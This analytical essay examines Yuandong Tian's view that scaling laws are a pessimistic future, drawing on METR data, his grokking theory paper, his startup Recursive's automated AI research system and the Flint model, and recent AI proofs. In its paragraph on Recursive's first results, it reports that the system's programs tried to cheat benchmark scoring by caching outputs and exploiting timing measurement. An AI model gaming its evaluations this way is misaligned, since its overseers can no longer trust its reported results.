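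Unusually direct evidence on this arrived in December 2026. OpenAI had published the pre-training losses of its models back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's. Loss has kept falling at both companies. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) compares the losses with an index of overall capability that Anthropic uses. The small drop in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, from 0.904 to about 0.876 (3%), came with a real gain in capability, from 127 to 137 on the index.

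However, o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o and scored 142.5, and o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. The extra training that turned a language model into a reasoning model therefore improved the score more than the lower loss did, though RL also uses a lot of compute. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pre-training loss doesn't measure what a model learns from RL. A pessimistic curve for pre-training loss can therefore be correct and still be a poor forecast of what models will be able to do.

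### Has progress slowed?

Tian's pessimism about scaling laws hasn't held up. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) saw no sign of saturation at the end of the year, and progress in 2026 seems to have been even faster.

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

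Results on tasks that call for judgment were weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This pattern fits Tian's account of RL quite well, since models have improved most where a checker can turn their own attempts into good training data. It isn't a plateau, though, because models are also improving on the hard-to-score tasks.

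According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a second METR study found that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research and saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But if the finding is even roughly right, progress was speeding up when Tian gave his interview. Anyone who took "pessimistic future" to mean that models were about to stall has been badly wrong so far.

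Patel's own views show that the data gap has little to do with a plateau. Five months after his essay on the gap, Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he expected superintelligence by 2030. He still thought that models learn inefficiently, and he repeated that they are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

### Has scale or better methods done the work?

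Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The rate varies a lot with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 but only 3.23-fold on AIME problems.

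Meanwhile, staying at the frontier keeps getting more expensive. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This roughly 90-fold increase isn't a clean measure of what progress costs, because much of the money pays for serving customers. Falling prices don't refute Tian, because he was talking about the cost of the next advance. Existing capabilities are also getting cheaper partly because of the better methods he wants.

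On methods, Kaplan's view is close to Tian's, which is surprising because Kaplan's 2020 paper did more than any other to establish scaling laws. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. This is Anthropic's account of itself.

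A rough calculation also supports this. If a model makes an uncorrected mistake on 1% of the steps in a task, it will finish a 69-step task about half the time. At 0.5%, it will finish a 138-step task about as often, so halving the error rate doubles the time horizon. If mistakes fell in proportion to reducible loss, each doubling would take between 100 and a million times more pre-training compute. The actual doublings took 3.6 months each, and a company whose compute spending grows fourfold a year increases it by about half in that time. Mistakes may not fall in proportion to loss, and models can catch some of their own errors, but it's hard to see how bigger pre-training runs alone could have produced METR's curve.

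Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better methods. How much they need is disputed. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of the pace of progress from extra research labour rules out a shortage of compute tightly limiting progress now, but not later. He adds that some improvements may only appear at larger scales. If so, a laboratory that stopped scaling would also stop finding some of the better methods.

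The more serious complication for Tian is that "better methods" may mostly be ways of getting more good data. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count almost everything that improves a model without more training compute, including better data. Patel doubts that models have become much more efficient learners in the past few years. He thinks laboratories have mostly widened and improved what models learn from, by paying hundreds of experts per skill for examples and by running RL. If he's right, methods have mattered more than size. But there has been far less visible progress on the methods Tian was asking for, which would need less good data.

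### Tian's restatements in March and June 2026

In March 2026 *The Coming AI Flood* summarised Tian as describing a "path dependency", in which large laboratories keep investing in scaling because it is safe and proven. It says that the field is approaching a point where ten times the resources yield only marginal gains, and that the next leap will come from changing how models represent and store knowledge. The wording is the summary's, and "approaching" differs slightly from the November 2025 argument, since a power law has diminishing returns from the start. Either the summary is imprecise or Tian had moved a little towards predicting a slowdown.

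In the same piece, Tian ranks data as a company's most lasting advantage, followed by infrastructure, because new algorithms spread through Silicon Valley within two or three months. This is a bit at odds with wanting everyone to look for better methods. A discovery that rivals adopt that quickly may be excellent for the field but a poor investment for the laboratory that paid for it, which would help explain the path dependency.

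Tian makes the point again, more briefly, in the June 2026 interview. According to the summary that 虎嗅 put above the transcript, piling up compute is unsustainable and companies will increasingly compete on model architecture. The interviewer also reminded Tian of his earlier remark that researchers will have to understand what goes on inside models whether scaling succeeds or fails, which suggests he considered its success an open question. Also according to the summary, Tian said that AI could already do most of the work of Level 4 and Level 5 engineers at big technology companies, and that layoffs would accelerate over the next three to five years. He could say this and still expect models to stall, given his concession about applications, but it doesn't sound much like a forecast of stagnation.

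## What does Tian propose in place of more scale?

Tian proposes working out how neural networks learn, so that researchers can design better training methods deliberately. He also proposes having AI systems do the research. He pursued the first idea for years at Meta and co-founded Recursive Superintelligence largely to pursue the second. Automated research doesn't always advance the first goal, because it can find improvements that nobody understands.

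### Grokking on a clock

Tian's most developed example of the first proposal is his September 2025 paper, *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*. Grokking is a network's delayed change during training from memorizing the examples to solving unseen cases. The paper studies it in small networks that learn group operations, which are well-behaved rules for combining any two elements of a set. One example is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. If the clock has M numbers, the full addition table has M² entries. Tian trains a network on some of the entries and tests it on the rest.

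The network has two layers. Each node in the hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function. The output layer combines the nodes' activations into a score for each of the M possible answers.

At first, only the output layer learns much. The hidden layer still has its random starting weights, and the output layer finds some combination of these random features that fits the training examples. The network now gets those examples right and most others wrong.

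The hidden layer learns from a correction signal that comes back from the output layer. This signal starts as noise and becomes informative as the output layer improves. But if the output layer fitted the examples perfectly, there would be no error left to correct and the signal would vanish. Weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero, prevents a perfect fit, so some signal remains. With M = 71 and 40% of the table, networks grokked with a small amount of weight decay and failed to without it. (Weight decay isn't strictly necessary, because there are other ways to preserve the signal.)

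In the second stage, each hidden node learns independently. Tian proves that its weights, w, climb a landscape whose height is an "energy":

E(w) = ½ ‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²

Here X contains the training inputs, Y contains the correct answers (shifted to average zero), and σ is the nonlinear function. The energy is high when a node's activations line up well with the answers, and each peak is a feature the node can learn. For modular addition with the whole table and an odd M, every peak is a wave of a single frequency around the clock. Waves suit the problem because adding numbers on a clock amounts to adding angles, which works just as well for pairs missing from the training data. They also require only about 2M nodes, whereas memorizing every pair separately would take M².

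In the third stage, the nodes start to affect each other. Nodes with similar features push each other apart, and the correction signal shifts towards features that are still missing.

The shape of the landscape depends on the training data. The wave peaks remain if there are enough examples, but with too few, the only peaks are ones where the network memorizes particular pairs. In between, both kinds exist, and the memorizing peaks can be higher. With M = 127 and 20% of the table, networks that learned in small steps settled on the wave peaks. Networks that learned in larger steps ended up on much higher memorizing peaks, so reaching a higher peak can make a network generalize worse.

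### How much data is enough?

Tian's data result says how many random entries from the table will keep the wave peaks in place. With probability at least 1 − δ, they survive if the number of examples, n, satisfies

n ≳ d² · M · log(M/δ)

where d is the dimension of the feature, which is 1 for modular addition. The requirement is therefore on the order of M log M, although the full table has M² entries. For M = 1,000, M log M is about 7,000 (using natural logarithms) and the table has 1,000,000 entries, so the network would need about 0.7% of it.

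However, ≳ leaves out a constant factor, and the figure of 7,000 is right only if that factor is 1. Tian's M = 127 experiment suggests its rough size. M log M is about 615 there, and he used 3,225 examples, about five times as many, with both memorizing and generalizing still possible. A factor of five would raise the figure for M = 1,000 to about 35,000 examples, or 3.5% of the table. The share needed still falls as M grows, and in Tian's experiments the boundary between memorizing and generalizing closely followed the predicted curve for several kinds of group.

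The "scaling laws" in the paper's title are thresholds like this one, which differ from the loss curves that Tian calls pessimistic. The proof relies on strong assumptions: the data has the structure of a group, the examples are a uniform random sample, and the nonlinear function is a simple quadratic. It shows that the good peaks exist, but not that training will reach them or how long that would take. Tian also proves that if all the examples share the same answer, every peak is a memorizing one, however many examples there are.

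None of this shows that a language model could learn from so little data. One rule generates every entry in an addition table, so each example is evidence about all the others. Text reflects an enormous number of rules and exceptions, as well as facts that follow from no rule, such as the capital of Mongolia, which nobody can predict from the capitals of other countries. There is therefore no reason to believe the number that M log M gives for text. If 30 trillion tokens of training text were treated as a full table, M would be about 5.5 million and M log M would be about 85 million tokens, which is less than a person hears by adulthood.

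Two later papers support the general picture but don't really test the bound. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, used a more complicated group, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Their networks memorized the training examples within 390 steps but took a median of 64,050 steps to generalize. They calculated from the group's structure alone which 16-dimensional part of the 120-dimensional embedding space the network would end up using. They built that part from the same mathematical components as Tian's peaks. When they restricted the network to it from the start, the network generalized in a median of 150 steps.

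Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, treated grokking on a 97-number clock as a phase transition, like a magnet losing its magnetism as it heats up. They used two methods to estimate the numbers that describe the transition, and the results agreed to within 1–10%. The main experiments in the two papers used 40% and 50% of the table, so we can learn little from them about how the data requirement grows with M.

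### From clocks to language models

In October 2025 Tian claimed more broadly that representation learning underlies reasoning, and that only understanding the mechanism will help once data runs out.

The clock example fits the first claim well. A network that represents numbers as waves needs very little further reasoning, while one that doesn't can only look answers up. For language models, the claim is probably incomplete, because the base model that improved so much when its answers began with "Okay" probably already had suitable representations and wasn't using them.

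The second claim also has some support. Tian's analysis suggested that setting the output layer's weights to zero at the start would remove noise from the early correction signal. When he tried it, the networks learned faster. Deeper networks with scarce data needed as few as 100 passes through the data instead of 1,000. This is the kind of benefit he expects from theory, although he showed it only on toy problems.

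But "only" is too strong, because researchers were already using Muon, a recent training method, before the paper helped explain why it works well. Trial and error has produced many of the field's best methods, and Tian's own company is now automating it.

### Recursive Superintelligence and the case for interpretability

Recursive came out of stealth in May 2026 with $650 million in funding, a $4.65 billion valuation, fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). It plans to build AI that improves AI, then extend the approach to other sciences. In its launch statement, which appears in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company calls this the fastest path to superintelligence.

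Tian is one of the company's eight co-founders, and Richard Socher, formerly Salesforce's chief scientist, is the chief executive. In the June 2026 interview that 虎嗅 carried, Tian said he works on modelling, post-training and the software that lets models act as agents. He described the long-term aim as a system that turns computing resources into new knowledge. AI would first take over the repetitive parts of research and later look for new ideas itself.

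He also said that he had more or less decided to join by the November 2025 interview in which he called scaling laws a pessimistic future. He therefore already had a personal stake in finding an alternative.

Tian sees interpretability as central to the company's plan because it could improve safety and reduce training costs. If people can see how a model works inside, he argues, they can judge what threats it might pose, and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a sign that the system has gone out of bounds. Training a model can take thousands or tens of thousands of chips, and researchers often have to wait until the end to find out whether it is any good. If they understood its internals better, they could spot a bad run early and stop it.

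Jeong and colleagues' experiments are a small example of the second idea. In ordinary runs, the network's internal representations moved towards the right part of the space long before its test scores improved, so someone watching them could have predicted success much earlier. But Jeong and colleagues used group theory to work out where to look, and nobody can yet do the equivalent calculation for a language model. Tian gave no figure for how much compute interpretability would save.

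According to the summary above the interview transcript, the company's technology was at 1 to 2 in early June on a scale where 10 is the goal, and each step toward that goal has practical uses.

### What the automated researcher has found so far

A few days later, the company published its first results, in Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). The system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. It set records on three benchmarks:

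| Task | Previous best | Recursive's system |
|---|---|---|
| Train the best small language model in five minutes on one chip (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| Train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Write efficient low-level code for 235 chip operations (1.0 is the estimated hardware limit) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The second result was hard to get, even though it looks tiny. 机器之心's *Anthropic警告的递归AI，田渊栋新公司刚刚走出了「第一步」* (2026) reports that people had already made 83 recorded improvements to that benchmark, cutting the time from about 45 minutes. The team members said they weren't experts in the kind of code used in the third task and that the ideas came from the system.

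It's less clear how original the ideas were. One of the biggest gains on the first task came from a richer way to store information about pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens, which 机器之心 describes as a new variant of a known approach. The system also did very well when it started from a much cruder program, but Recursive concedes that this doesn't prove the system rediscovered the techniques independently, because many of the public ones may have been in the underlying models' training data.

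The benchmarks were also unusually favourable, because experiments were short and success was measured by a single number. Even so, besthub.dev's *Recursive AI’s First Results* reports attempts to cheat the scoring on all three. Some programs stored outputs for reuse or exploited how the benchmark measured time, and Recursive had to keep tightening its checks.

Improvements on small models also don't necessarily carry over to large ones. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a related speed benchmark, and the company says it has no strong conviction that methods found this way would scale. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tried something closer to ordinary research by asking frontier models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved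 15% of the human method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

### Why would Tian's company train a language model?

On 21 October 2026 Recursive released Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it uses only some of its parameters for each token (2.5 billion of 40 billion). Recursive's *Introducing Flint* says that a small team of people and agents built it from scratch in under four months. The company's automated research system, now called the Eureka Machine, helped with nearly every part of the process.

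For example, the system started from a design with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and searched for one that would run faster without being worse at coding. After training, it found a way to compress the model that lowered scores by less than 0.7 points across the benchmarks. It also rewrote the code that runs the model on particular chips.

Flint beats other mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters on coding-agent benchmarks. 杨 (2026), in *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布*, reports a score of 89.7% on one of them, SWE-bench Pro v2. Recursive still advises users to break complex tasks into smaller ones and says Flint may need more guidance than the large closed models. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, goes slightly further than the company's phrase "people and agents", which leaves open who did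 most of the work.

Flint is consistent with Tian's earlier criticism, which was of relying on scale and not of language models themselves. A small model that gets its advantage from better design is close to what he asked for. A company that wants to automate AI research also needs a complete model-building process to practise on.

But Flint isn't much evidence for Tian's argument about data. Recursive's main efficiency claims are about how fast the model runs, which has little to do with how much text it had to learn from. To support his argument, the company would have to show that Flint learned as much as its rivals from far less text.

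Automated research also needs a lot of computing power. In July 2026 Recursive signed a $410 million, multi-year deal with Amazon's cloud division. That is less than Anthropic spends on compute in four days at its recent rate, so Recursive is hardly trying to win on scale. But a system that improves by running huge numbers of experiments will do better with more chips, and Tian acknowledged in June that recursive self-improvement requires a lot of compute.

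The loop isn't closed yet either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* notes that "recursive self-improvement" often means AI research with no human intervention, and that people still set the priorities and judge the results. To reach that point, Recursive would also have to build models that make the Eureka Machine better at research. The company describes that as its goal and Flint as the starting point.

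### Can machines have insights?

Tian's bet on automated research depends on how much of a researcher's work AI can do, and he has partly changed his mind about that. 网易's *对谈田渊栋* (2026), an August interview by the Chinese outlet LatePost, begins with the interviewer recalling Tian's view in May 2025 that AI wouldn't replace top researchers soon. He thought they could pick up a precise, subtle connection from a few examples, whereas large models needed masses of data to learn statistical patterns.

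Three months after that conversation, he worked on the grokking paper with GPT-5. He supplied the direction, and the model refined ideas, proved theorems and wrote code. He told LatePost that the experience convinced him he no longer needed interns, and that AI might replace him in about five years. He decided he would rather start a company to do this than wait for it to happen.

According to the paper's more guarded disclosure, many of the proofs that language models proposed were subtly wrong and needed substantial correction. Tian chose the problem, suggested the statements to prove and found the mistakes. So in 2025 the models were productive assistants but needed an expert to supervise them.

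In August 2026 he still thought models couldn't replace the best human researchers. He said Anthropic's recent results mostly came from combining fairly conventional methods on tasks with clear goals and scores. In one, Claude agents had closed 97% of a performance gap on a problem where two people had closed 23% in a week. His description applies equally well to Recursive's own June results. He said real research often involves problems that nobody knows how to solve, and that such work was still very hard for AI. It requires taste, a sense of direction, and the ability to take a concept from a messy situation and apply it somewhere new. He called this creativity, or the human version of grokking.

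That assessment was soon out of date. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. On 6 October it released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which optimization problems are hard even to approximate, along with a version that a computer could check. Scott Aaronson's October 2026 post *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November, also with AI.

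Nobody knew how to solve these problems, and a completely new construction is hard to dismiss as a combination of conventional methods. The solutions are strong evidence that AI can make breakthroughs, but weaker evidence about its taste in choosing problems, since mathematicians had chosen these long before, and about its ability to do research where there is no proof to check. The poor results in Owen and Bye's experiment suggest that inventing a useful training method may still be harder for AI, although their budget was probably far smaller than OpenAI's.

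The proofs also don't show that machines have insights in the way Tian admires, from very little data. According to posts that Latent Space collected, about 10,000 agents worked together on Navier–Stokes, after roughly a year of multi-agent reinforcement learning. If that's right, the agents used an enormous amount of computing power to do what Tian expected to require a more human kind of learning. He may still be right that a much more efficient method exists. But it no longer looks necessary for original mathematics, and the five years he gave himself in August 2025 now seem too long for at least the theorem-proving part of his job.
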